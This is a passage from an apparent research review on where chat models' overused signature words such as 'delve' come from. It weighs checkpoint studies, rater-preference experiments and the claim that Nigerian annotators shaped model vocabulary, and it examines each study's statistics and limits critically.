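| finding | 0.080 | 0.055 |
| furthermore | 0.077 | 0.075 |
| research | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| additionally | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| highlight | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| crucial | 0.053 | 0.052 |

For "furthermore", "highlight" and "crucial", the two scores are almost equal, so nearly all the overuse appeared after pretraining. But the base models already overused "suggest" by 0.096, slightly more than the instruct models did, so later training did not create that overuse.

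TPS is biased against words that the base model already overuses, because it subtracts the base model's excess over human use twice. In the example above, the word gained 0.08 after the base stage, but its TPS is only 0.06. If the prevalences were 10% for people, 15% for the base model and 20% for the instruct model, the TPS would be zero, even though half the overuse arose after pretraining. A low TPS is therefore no evidence against the sharpening explanation, which starts from words that the base model already slightly favours.

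Both scores also give the most weight to common words. The words with the highest TPS values are "to", "these" and "this". A word that went from 1 in 10,000 stretches to 50 in 10,000 would become fifty times as common but score only about 0.005. Juzek and colleagues recognise this and suggest using ratios to detect such words. Most of the famous signature words, including "delve", are rare enough to require ratios.

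Juzek and colleagues score a whole body of text by squaring the LAS of every word in it, averaging the squares and taking the square root. A lower score means the text is closer to human usage. The human text scores 0.0304 rather than zero because it contains many common words that the models use at different rates. In *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026) calculated a similar overall score from TPS and divided the instruct version's score by the base version's. The table shows their ratios alongside the LAS scores from a follow-up sample of 8,400 abstracts.

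| Family | Base LAS | Instruct LAS | TPS ratio, instruct to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.0346 | 0.0306 | 1.73 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.0345 | 0.0317 | 1.42 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0326 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.0331 | 0.0338 | 1.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0333 | 0.0320 | above 1 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 0.0329 | 0.0304 | above 1 |

The instruct versions are closer to human usage in five of the six families because later training largely corrects the base models' own habits, such as overusing "result", "also" and "that". When Juzek and colleagues looked only at content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), the instruct versions' advantage shrank in two families and reversed in the other four. Later training seems to have made the models' use of grammar words more human and their use of content words, which readers notice, less so.

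Ming and colleagues also found that, in most model families and word classes, the instruct versions shifted towards content words of French or Latin origin, such as "enhance" and "nuanced". These tend to sound more formal in English than words of Germanic origin, and the researchers tentatively describe the shift as a move towards a "language of prestige".

Despite the name Triangulated Preference Shift, these measures do not show how much of the overuse is due to preference tuning. Falcon's ratio of 1.73 means that its instruct text scores 73% higher on the shifted words than its base text, not that preference tuning caused 73% of the overuse. Ming and colleagues use "preference learning stage" for all training after pretraining that is meant to align a model with human expectations, and they state that the measure cannot separate SFT from preference optimization.

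The base models had very probably seen many of these abstracts in pretraining, which could make their continuations look more human than they would on new text. Juzek and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the differences between versions of the same model.

### Checkpoints between SFT and preference tuning

A few open projects publish a checkpoint after every training stage, so researchers can separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) used these checkpoints to follow a single word. Parikh asked 105 models to "pick a word", and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". He then gave the same prompt to each checkpoint of OLMo 3.1 32B about 200 times. He also gave each checkpoint 96 one-word tasks, such as naming a tree, and measured how often its answer matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

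| Stage of OLMo 3.1 32B | Answers "serendipity" | Gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 23% |
| After SFT | 14% | 54% |
| After DPO | 7% | 58% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2% | 57% |

"Serendipity" appeared with SFT, and preference tuning then halved its rate. This is a real example of the third history described earlier, in which SFT overshoots and later stages reduce the rate. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would have shown a rise from 0% to 2% and missed the higher rate after SFT.

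The base model already leaned towards the usual answers despite its zero, because part of the jump at SFT comes from learning to answer a question at all. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that the checkpoints gave to about six popular answers in each category. The base models ranked the most common answer first in 56–68% of categories, against 17% by chance. In the 32B model, SFT left that share at 68% but raised the average probability of the top answer, relative to the other candidates, from 0.44 to 0.58.

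That ranking does not simply follow word frequency. The models' most common answer was the most frequent word in ordinary text in only 14 of the 96 categories, and "serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. However, choosing a word on request is very different from overusing one in an abstract. The smaller OLMo and Tülu checkpoints also never answered "serendipity" in 50 attempts per stage.

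A training stage's effect also depends on the stages before it. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tracks the word "wait", which reasoning models often use when they reconsider a step. When the developers of Olmo 3 applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the word became about two and a half times as frequent. When they applied it after SFT and preference tuning, its frequency rose by only about 15%. The model had already picked up the word in pretraining or midtraining.

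In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3 at matching training stages. Many of the differences, such as how the models open and close an answer, became pronounced during SFT. Preference tuning then widened some of these differences and narrowed others, while the wording of the two models' answers overlapped more. Qiu and colleagues did not treat the base models as directly comparable, because those models had to be shown example answers first.

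These results suggest that SFT deserves more attention than the early work on "delve" gave it. But they come from open models, which may not be the ones that overuse words the most. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts a Mandarin construction that commercial chat models overuse. Human writers used it 0.942 times per 10,000 characters, and the commercial models used it 2.38 to 8.68 times. Ten of 12 open checkpoints stayed below 0.5, so a study of only those ten would find no overuse.

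The most useful missing experiment would be simple to run. Researchers could have the Olmo 3 checkpoint from each training stage continue the same abstracts, then count "underscore", "intricate" and the other focal words in the output. Juzek and colleagues recommend a related check, looking for the words in OLMo's published tuning data.

### Loss of variety is not the same as overuse

Several researchers have measured how tuning reduces the variety of a model's answers, but their results don't directly show when signature words appear. In the most detailed of these studies, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) collected 16 answers to each prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, on 15 tasks ranging from mathematics to fiction. To measure semantic diversity, they used a program that turns each answer into a list of numbers representing its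 meaning, and calculated how far apart the answers were on average.

Olmo 3 comes in several lines that share a base model. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and preference tuning. The table shows, in percentage points, how much of the base model's semantic diversity each training stage removed or restored.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
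|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training but lost their variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the data. In SFT, Think learned from about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, and its answers became so similar that DPO had little variety left to remove. Instruct learned from a broader range of sources. Its developers started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost 62% of its diversity. Instruct's own SFT therefore restored some variety, and the 38% figure is the loss that remained.

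Lexical diversity followed a different course. Karouzos and colleagues measured it by counting distinct words and short word sequences, adjusted for length. From the base model to the tuned versions, it generally held steady or rose, even as the answers became more alike in meaning. In Think's stories, for instance, lexical diversity went from 0.23 to 0.80 while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. (The final reinforcement learning stage did lower lexical diversity on nearly all tasks.)

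Neither measure can detect a signature word. Diversity is how much a model's answers differ from one another, while overuse is how much more often a word appears than in human text. A model could give the same answer 16 times in ordinary English, with no diversity and no overuse. It could also write 16 stories with entirely different plots and name every hero Elias. If it wrote 16 abstracts of 200 words and used "underscore" once in each, its rate would be 5,000 opm, more than three times GPT-4o-mini's rate for the word, but 16 repeats among 3,200 words would barely change a count of distinct words.

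So we cannot conclude from the 62% and 38% that SFT introduced the favourite words, or from the rise in lexical diversity that tuning left vocabulary unchanged. But the small loss in Think at DPO suggests that a stage's measured effect can depend on what earlier stages have already done, and this could apply to word choice too. If SFT had already made "underscore" very common in some model, preference tuning might add little, and a comparison of the checkpoints before and after it would make it seem to have little effect on the word. The same preference tuning might make the word much more common in a model that had previously used it at an ordinary rate.

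## Do human raters prefer texts that contain these words?

Comparing checkpoints can show when a word becomes common, but not whether raters preferred it. If human raters cause the overuse, they must prefer answers that contain signature words, at least slightly and on average. Researchers can test this by showing people versions of a text with and without these words and asking which is better.

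### Vocabulary as a sign of quality

Juzek and Ward suggest why raters might have such a preference. Companies often pay raters badly and put them under time pressure. Judging whether an answer is correct and well argued takes effort, especially on an unfamiliar subject, while a word like "intricate" is easy to spot. A hurried rater might therefore treat learned-sounding vocabulary as a sign of quality, and preference tuning would train the model to use it. Juzek and Ward doubt that many of the rated texts were scientific. They think it more likely that raters judged academic writing in general and that the model then carried the vocabulary over into scientific writing.

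There is good evidence that ratings correlate with surface features that raters were not asked about. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 people said they wanted from an AI with how they rated 29,347 answers from 21 models. The survey covered seven qualities, such as factuality and helpfulness. Among answers to the same prompt, features outside the survey, such as length, formatting and refusal language, predicted ratings at least as well as the researchers' text measures of the seven qualities, perhaps partly because those measures were crude. People who valued a quality did tend to favour models that others perceived as strong on it.

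Chen and colleagues did not look at individual words. An example in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) suggests that a single phrase can hold a rater's attention. Estimates of where the rater looked cluster on an odd remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, in the answer that the rater chose. But attention to one strange phrase does not show that raters prefer words like "underscore".

### The first experiment

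In 2024, Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 write two new versions of short PubMed abstracts from 2020. The prompt for the first version suggested four of the 21 focal words, chosen at random, and a script had the model revise the text until it contained at least three focal words. The prompt for the second version banned all 21, along with 21 other words found in a similar way. Well over half of the first versions had "delve" in the first sentence, so the researchers chose 15 pairs with "delve" there and 15 without.

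The study had 201 participants in India. Each participant saw five of these test pairs, mixed with ten distractor pairs without focal words and a few checks of attention and English. After exclusions, 607 ratings of test pairs remained, about 20 per pair.

Overall, participants slightly preferred the versions without focal words, but the difference from the distractors was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). When the abstract with focal words opened with "delve", participants chose the other version about 58% of the time (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with focal words about 52% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split (p = 0.651).

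Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI. If so, we can infer little from the result about the people who rated ChatGPT's early answers, before the word became notorious.

The researchers also later recognized a flaw in how they had made the texts. If a study makes no comparison, a model told to use "surpasses" must invent one or use the word badly. Readers may then reject the abstract because it is worse, even if they like the word. With only 607 ratings, chance alone can easily shift the result by four percentage points, so the experiment was unlikely to detect a slight preference in either direction.

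### The second experiment

For their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward let the words occur naturally. They had GPT-4o reduce each of 50 PubMed abstracts to keywords, then had Llama 3.2-3B Instruct write 500 abstracts of about 100 words from each set of keywords. The resulting 25,000 variants differed because the model chooses words partly at random. Juzek and Ward discarded variants with fewer than 90 or more than 110 words and, because of the backlash against "delve", those containing any of the 21 focal words. This left 8,710 variants.

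They then gave each variant an LHF-Score, where LHF stands for "learning from human feedback", their term for RLHF and DPO together. The score uses the words that Llama's instruct version had used significantly more than its base version when both completed half-abstracts. Each time one of these words appears, it adds its percentage increase divided by 1,000:

LHF-Score(w) = (1/1000) × 100 × (instruct opm − base opm) / base opm

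"Reliance" scores 3.19 in the sentence "Secondly, staffing shortages necessitate reliance on agency nurses" because the instruct version used the word 3,194% more than the base version did. "Staffing" scores 2.03, "secondly" 1.60 and "necessitate" 1.48. The whole sentence would score 8.30 if none of its other words had become more frequent. A plainer version, such as "Also, wards with too few staff depend on agency nurses," would score zero if none of its words had.

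For each of the 50 original abstracts, Juzek and Ward compared the highest-scoring variant with the lowest-scoring one. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest score differences, making sure the two variants in each pair were about the same length. The high-scoring variants averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones 1.7 points and 104 words.

The researchers wanted participants who resembled the raters technology companies often recruit, so they chose 400 people from Global South countries in which English has official status or many people speak it. About 90% were from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. The researchers asked each participant to judge 20 test pairs and five check items. After exclusions, 4,039 ratings remained, or about 135 per pair. Participants preferred the high-scoring variant 52.4% of the time, a statistically significant difference from an even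 split (χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01).

### How much the 52.4% can support

The evidence for a preference is weaker than that p-value indicates. The chi-square test assumes the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they came from 213 people who judged the same 30 pairs. If the high-scoring variant in one pair happens to be better written, most of that pair's 135 ratings will favor it.

Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gave the same estimate, with participants choosing the high-scoring variant 52.4% of the time. The reported z-value of 33.2 tests this estimate against 0%, but indifferent raters would choose that variant 50% of the time. The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the z-value against 50% is only about 1.5 (p ≈ 0.13), and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 56%. The model also implies that the preference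 typically varied by about 8 points from pair to pair, more than three times the average preference of 2.4 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out that raters are indifferent to these words in general. Testing more pairs would reduce this uncertainty more than collecting additional ratings of the same 30.

If raters' taste drove the increases, we would expect them to like "nuanced", the word that increased most between Llama's base and instruct versions. It scores 8.3 on its own, about as much as the entire sentence about nurses. But participants chose the high-scoring variant only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. (These figures imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word.)

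Juzek and Ward did not plan this comparison, and they suggest that "nuanced" may have put participants off in the same way as "delve". That is possible, since Meta's raters could have liked the word before people learned to associate it with AI. The score is also unreliable for rare words. The base version used "nuanced" only once, and two more uses would have cut the word's score from 8.3 to about 2.7. Even so, the 54.5% found without these pairs should not be treated as the real result, because removing unfavourable pairs after seeing the data would make almost any preference look stronger.

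The experiment also did not test the best-known words. Juzek and Ward write that human evaluators favour the words that earlier research identified as overused, but 21 of the 32 words on their list are the focal words, which they had removed from the abstracts. Only the other 11, such as "crucial", "pivotal" and "meticulous", could have appeared in them. Neither experiment shows that people prefer texts with "intricate" or "underscore".

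Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants: 158 for failing attention checks, 18 for answering too fast and 11 for completing too few items. They note that other online studies have similar exclusion rates, and random clicking would hide a real preference. But the hypothesis is about hurried raters, and these rules removed many of the most hurried participants. Such people might rely more on vocabulary than careful readers do, or they might not read at all. If all the missing ratings had been random, the overall preference would have been about 51.2%. Neither experiment varied how much time participants had, so we don't know whether haste makes people favour these words.

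Other features of the text may also have influenced the choices. An abstract with "firstly" and "secondly" sets out its points in order, and one with "generalizability" probably discusses how far its findings apply. Participants may have liked the structure or the caution. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but acknowledge they can't rule it out.

Changing a single word, such as "highlight" to "underscore", would avoid this problem but require far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 52.4% preference, a study needs about 3,400 independent ratings. If changing one word produced a preference of only 50.5%, the study would need about 78,000. Juzek and Ward therefore chose pairs with large differences. A preference too small for an experiment of their size to detect could still matter if later training enlarged it.

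### What raters reward in real feedback data

Developers' feedback datasets contain many more judgements than these experiments, and researchers have begun to work out what raters reward in them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) searched seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. For each pair of answers, they turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break these differences down into 32 recurring features per dataset, and used a language model to describe each feature in words. They also estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

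The table shows some of the features related to style, with the estimated change in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | neutral tone without profanity | +14 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | long, reflective essay style | +10 |
| PRISM | neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| Reddit | informal language or slang | +7 |
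| Community Alignment | cultural or spiritual reflections in place of practical details | −25 |
| Community Alignment | narrative prose in place of lists | −48 |

The most consistent preferences were for direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, and there was no sign of a general preference for ornate prose. Preferences about tone differed between datasets, so training on PRISM's ratings would encourage formality, while training on Reddit votes would encourage slang.

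None of the features that Movva and colleagues list concerns signature words, though one is avoiding the phrase "As an AI". Their method could easily miss a preference for signature words, because replacing "highlight" with "underscore" barely changes an answer's meaning and so would barely change the numbers that represent it. On average, the features also captured only 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. A preference for certain words could account for part of the remaining third, but so could many other things.

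Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, tested whether raters prefer more formal answers. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash decide which of two answers used more formal language, and compared its decisions with raters' choices. Their measure, strength, equals the share of pairs in which raters chose the more formal answer minus the share in which they chose the less formal one. In the MultiPref dataset, strength was 0.10 and 0.11 for two sets of expert ratings, 0.12 and 0.13 for two sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.17 for GPT-4-Turbo's ratings.

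On the same scale, the preference in Juzek and Ward's second experiment is about 0.05. MultiPref raters' preference for formality is therefore larger, although some of it may be a preference for length. They strongly favoured longer answers (0.30 to 0.37), and longer answers may tend to be more formal.

This suggests a variant of the hypothesis in which raters reward a formal style and the signature words come with it, whether or not anyone notices them. That would explain why so many of the words sound formal. But this variant has the same limit as the register account, because a preference for formality would have to push the model well beyond formal human writing.

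### Expert and lay readers

Readers who recognise overwriting tend to dislike it, so the hypothesis is more plausible if raters are less bothered by it than professional writers are. Studies of fiction support such a difference. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words in which three chat models and writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors. The passages were judged by 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers, who did not know which ones came from a model. When the models worked from instructions and sample passages alone, the trained writers chose the model's passage for its writing quality about 27% of the time, and the general readers chose it about 57% of the time.

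Trained writers were less likely to choose passages that an AI detector flagged with confidence, and the density of clichés accounted for part of this effect. General readers did not penalise such passages, so they evidently tolerate the chat-model style, but the next part of the study suggests that they don't especially want it. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors, the detector flagged only 3% of its passages, down from 97%, and general readers chose the model's version about 70% of the time. If stock phrases had been part of the appeal, removing them should have made readers less likely to choose the model's passages. However, the extra training changed much more than vocabulary, so other improvements could have outweighed a liking for stock phrases.

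The reasons readers give also don't show a taste for ornate words. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Chakrabarty and Dhillon analysed the explanations of 28 trained writers and 131 lay judges in a similar comparison. Lay judges mostly praised passages for being clear, flowing well or being "easier to follow", although one admired an elaborate sentence about a berry as "very poetic". Trained writers paid more attention to voice and imagery and criticised repetition and overwriting. People can be wrong about why they prefer something, so a lay judge who praises clarity may still have responded to vocabulary. Lay judges also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, so any taste they share must be weak compared with their individual differences.

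*The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) provides the best evidence that lay readers value rich language. The study took 1,471 stories and the judgements of 101 readers from five earlier datasets, and trained a separate model to predict each reader's preferences from 17 features of the text. The readers fell into two groups. The mostly lay group gave more weight to sentence complexity, readability and lexical diversity, while the mostly expert group gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes of sentiment. In one dataset, lay readers often preferred machine-written film synopses, which had longer sentences and more varied vocabulary than the human ones but also scored as easier to read.

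These correlations come from fiction, and Marco and colleagues say that establishing causes would require experiments that change one feature at a time. Lexical diversity is also a poor proxy for the use of signature words. It reflects how many different words a writer uses, whether plain or ornate, and repeating the same few words lowers it. A reader who enjoys a varied vocabulary might like "tapestry" in one story and tire of it by the fifth. Raters who compare two answers to a single prompt may not see enough of a model's writing to notice the repetition.

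## Did the words come from the regional English of outsourced raters?

Raters may favour a word because it is ordinary in the English they learned at school and use at work. The best-known version of this explanation is that ChatGPT overuses "delve" because Nigerian workers helped to train it. That would explain why the word seemed odd to many British and American readers but not to those workers.

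### How "delve" became a Nigerian word

In April 2024, the investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that the word "delve" in a cold email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. He added that people use certain words only when they are writing and want to sound clever. In replies collected by the Nigerian news site TheCable (2024), many Nigerians said they had learned such words at school and used them in ordinary formal writing. Jemima Osunde recalled hearing "lackadaisical", "gallivant" and "perambulate" from school principals every week. Elnathan John called Graham's remark "dangerous and colonial". He said that teachers had flogged many Nigerians for speaking their own languages at school, and that Westerners still doubted their knowledge.

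About a week later, Alex Hern offered an explanation in a Guardian column. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, that the workers who trained the systems used the same language, and that the result was an AI system that "writes slightly like an African" (quoted in Ugwuanyi, 2026, *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*).

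Ugwuanyi, a Nigerian linguist, rejects both the claim and its tone. Hern called it "the final indignity" that African English would now sound like AI, which Ugwuanyi reads as implying that sounding African is a defect. Hern may have been sympathizing with Africans whose writing people would now mistake for a machine's. Ugwuanyi also objects that commentators picked out one word from many. In a ranking based on 50,000 ChatGPT responses, "delve" came ninth, behind words such as "explore" and "tapestry", and in another it came thirty-sixth. Even if Hern were right about "delve", there would still need to be evidence that Nigerians use "tapestry" and "underscore" unusually often.

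Some people accept a variant that doesn't involve raters. As *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?* (2025) describes it, the models learned from nearly the whole internet, and Nigerian usage spread from there. This is a form of the frequency account and has the same problem, since Nigerian web pages can't raise a word's average rate in the training data above its rate on those pages.

### A shared schooling

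Some African writers agree that chat models sound like them but give a different reason. The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang, in *im kenyan i dont write like chatgpt*, describes the composition paper in Kenya's national primary school examination. Markers rewarded a rich vocabulary, so classes memorised lists of "wow words". In a good composition, characters "strode purposefully" instead of walking.

Olang attributes the resemblance to formal written English rather than to raters. He says Kenyan schools preserved the formal English of the British Empire, while language models learned from books, academic papers and legal documents written in a similar style. Flaming Hydra's *Delving Into Reader's Digest* gives a comparable history for Nigeria, where its author suspects the Oxford English Dictionary and Reader's Digest set the standard for English.

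If these writers are right, African formal English and ChatGPT resemble each other because they have common sources, and the resemblance is not evidence that raters passed on their vocabulary. But Olang's explanation has the same problem as the register account. He lists "furthermore" among the words typical of both African formal English and ChatGPT, and Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, who compared six model families, found that nearly all the overuse of that word appeared after pretraining.

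Schooling could still matter in another way. A rater whose teachers gave marks for "wow words" may reward them in a chatbot's answers too. The cause would then be a lesson about good writing that schools in many countries teach, rather than a dialect. The replies to Graham contain a hint of this. Wale Lawal wrote that the exciting part of Nigerian English is its inventions, such as "razz" and "one kind", rather than its big words. None of these inventions is among the focal words. Raters would probably avoid informal words in paid work, so their absence doesn't show that Nigerians had no influence, but the focal words are all ones that formal writers everywhere share.

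### Writing answers and judging them

Hern's passage describes workers who provided examples of input and output. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarises the same column as describing workers who compared a model's answers and voted for the best. These are separate hypotheses about different stages of training.

If workers wrote example answers in their own English, SFT would teach the model to imitate those answers. A model that imitates well uses a word about as often as its examples do, so imitation alone would not make the word much more frequent than it is in the examples. The model should also copy other features of the workers' English, such as spelling. Nigerians generally follow British spelling, but ChatGPT leans towards American English. Ugwuanyi cites the linguist Christian Mair, who found that it often reverts to American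 norms even after a request for British ones. However, developers could have corrected the spelling and left the vocabulary alone. Ugwuanyi also writes that companies typically tell annotators to put correctness and consistency first, which would discourage regional usage of any kind.

If workers only judged answers, preference tuning could push a word far beyond the rate at which they use it themselves. But the model has to produce the word first, and the raters have to prefer answers that contain it. Familiarity alone doesn't give them a reason to. "Explore" is ordinary in American English, but nobody expects American raters to choose an answer because it contains that word. More plausibly, familiarity removes an objection. A rater in London might mark an answer down because "delve" sounds stilted, while a rater in Lagos would not notice the word. Something else, such as a taste for formal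 style, would still have to make raters favor answers that contain it.

### Who did which work

OpenAI has published a little about its early raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the 21 who answered a survey were more likely to be White and American. The company's next well-documented group worked on InstructGPT, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The contractors both wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, so either mechanism could have operated. The example answers covered about 13,000 prompts and the rankings about 33,000.

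*Decoding Alignment* (2025) summarises a survey in which 53% of these contractors were Southeast Asian and 17% American, so they were not mainly African. The paper found no further information for GPT-4 and later work, so the people who trained the versions of ChatGPT that made "delve" famous may have been quite different.

The best-documented African work for OpenAI was labelling harmful text. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, describes about three dozen employees of the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya. Between November 2021 and February 2022, they labelled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could build a detector for such text. Labelling a passage as violent does not teach a model to prefer "delve" to "explore". Perrigo adds that OpenAI does not name its contractors and that it is unclear whether OpenAI used any besides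 Sama.

The main link between Nigerian workers and this explanation is Remotasks, a platform that Scale AI launched in 2017. OpenAI was among Scale's clients, according to the Pulitzer Center. Musau (2024), in *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site*, lists copywriting, media labelling and AI model training among the tasks open to Kenyans, so some of the work could have involved chat models. Other tasks, such as labelling laser scans for self-driving cars, had nothing to do with language. In March 2024, Scale cut off workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, according to the journalist Jon Gold.

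None of these accounts identifies a Nigerian who wrote or ranked answers for ChatGPT. The industry is so large that some people in Nigeria probably did, but their share of the work could be anywhere from negligible to large.

### Is "delve" more common in Nigerian English?

Hern's explanation also holds only if Nigerians use the word unusually often. Juzek and Ward compared national varieties of English using the International Corpus of English, a set of matching collections from countries where people use English, and found none rich in the focal words. They concluded that this initial analysis did not support Hern's idea.

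The corpus is too small to reveal a moderate regional difference. Most varieties have about one million words, and even arXiv abstracts, the human collection where Juzek and Ward found "delves" most often, contain it only 3.2 times per million. A national collection would therefore have a handful of examples at best. If one country used the word four times as often as another, their collections might contain four examples and one, which could easily be chance. The check does rule out a huge difference, because a country that used "delves" as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did in its abstracts would have about 183 examples in its collection.

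Ugwuanyi used a much larger source, the NOW corpus of online news. Worldwide, "delve into" appeared 1.47 to 1.69 times per million words each year from 2018 to 2022, then rose to 4.68 in 2023. The highest national rates were in Asian countries and territories, including Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana were not near the top.

This ranking weakens the idea that "delve" is distinctively Nigerian, but it doesn't directly contradict Hern. He compared Nigeria with England and the US, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia but still well above both. He was also writing about business English, which is a different register from news. Ugwuanyi does not separate the national figures by year, so the ranking may partly reflect where journalists took up ChatGPT fastest.

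### A natural experiment with two generations of Llama

*Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* (Chooi, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find raters' English in a model. Chooi used the closure of Remotasks in Nigeria as a natural experiment. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, when Nigerians could still work on the platform, and Llama 3.1 in July 2024, more than four months after they lost access. (Chooi skipped Llama 3 because it came out only a month after the closure.) If Nigerian raters influence a model's English, tuning should have moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English but not Llama 3.1.

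Chooi had the base and tuned versions of both models answer two standard sets of test prompts, and collected about 224,000 to 257,000 bigrams from each. A bigram is a pair of neighbouring words, so "it is not" contains "it is" and "is not". Chooi compared these with about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English from the International Corpus of English and a sample of several million words of written American English.

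The next step was to measure how far each model's bigrams were from those of each human corpus, using the Jensen–Shannon distance:

D(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ P(i) log₂[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log₂[Q(i) / M(i)] )

P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of bigram i in the two texts, and M(i) is the average of those shares. The distance is 0 if the two texts use every bigram equally often and 1 if they have no bigram in common.

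Finally, Chooi subtracted each model's distance from Nigerian English from its distance from American English, and compared the results before and after tuning. This difference-in-differences design cancels out anything that makes a model and its base version equally close to one corpus, leaving only the change that came with tuning.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from American English | American minus Nigerian |
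|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models start in the same position. After tuning, the value in the last column rises by 0.0033 for Llama 2 and falls by 0.0016 for Llama 3.1, as the hypothesis predicts. Tuning moved both models further from both corpora, but it moved Llama 2 less far from the Nigerian corpus (0.0033) than from the American one (0.0066). Chooi's description of Llama 2 as moving towards Nigerian English is therefore true only in a relative sense.

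A bigger problem is that the base models were already closer to the Nigerian corpus by 0.0149, before any rater had influenced them. It is hard to believe that a network trained on the web writes more like a Nigerian than an American. The two corpora probably differ in genre, and they certainly differ in size, which also affects the distance. Whatever the reason, the gap is more than four times as large as the change Chooi attributes to raters. The subtraction removes this gap, but it can't remove a shift in genre that came with tuning. If the Nigerian corpus contains more essays and reports, any training that makes a model write more like a report will appear to make it more Nigerian. Chooi names this as a key limitation and knows of no pair of corpora that would avoid it. The paper also gives no margin of error for the differences.

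### The result on contractions

To see what lay behind the shift, Chooi gave each bigram a score:

score = (Nigerian share − American share) × (change in Llama 2 − change in Llama 3.1)

"Change" means the bigram's share in the tuned model minus its share in the base model. A bigram scores high if it is more common in the Nigerian corpus and its change was greater in Llama 2 than in Llama 3.1, or if it is more common in the American corpus and its change was greater in Llama 3.1. The ten highest-scoring bigrams on the Nigerian side included "it is" and "is not", and the ten on the American side included "it's a" and "it's not".

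Chooi links this to the status of formal English in Nigeria, where many people learn the language only at school and treat formality as a sign of education. But Chooi also cites a survey at one Nigerian college in which 87% of students used contractions in their writing, which is some evidence that the contrast is less sharp.

Tuning might make any model more formal, whoever rates it. Chooi replies that Llama 3.1 should then have avoided contractions too, but it moved towards them. This is a fair answer to the idea that all tuning has the same effect, but Meta may still have wanted a more relaxed assistant the second time and chosen its examples and instructions accordingly.

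Differences in content may also have contributed. Other bigrams on the American side include "I was" and "and then", which are typical of storytelling. When asked for a blog post about Hawaii in one of Chooi's examples, Llama 2 Chat writes mainly a numbered list of attractions, while the newer tuned model tells a first-person story. A writer who switched from lists to stories would use more of these bigrams, and probably more contractions, without changing dialect.

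### What the closure changed

The comparison also depends on Nigerians having worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1, and neither is certain. Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI, and notes that Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025, but cites no record of Nigerians rating Llama's answers. Meta could also have reused judgements that workers made before the closure for Llama 3.1.

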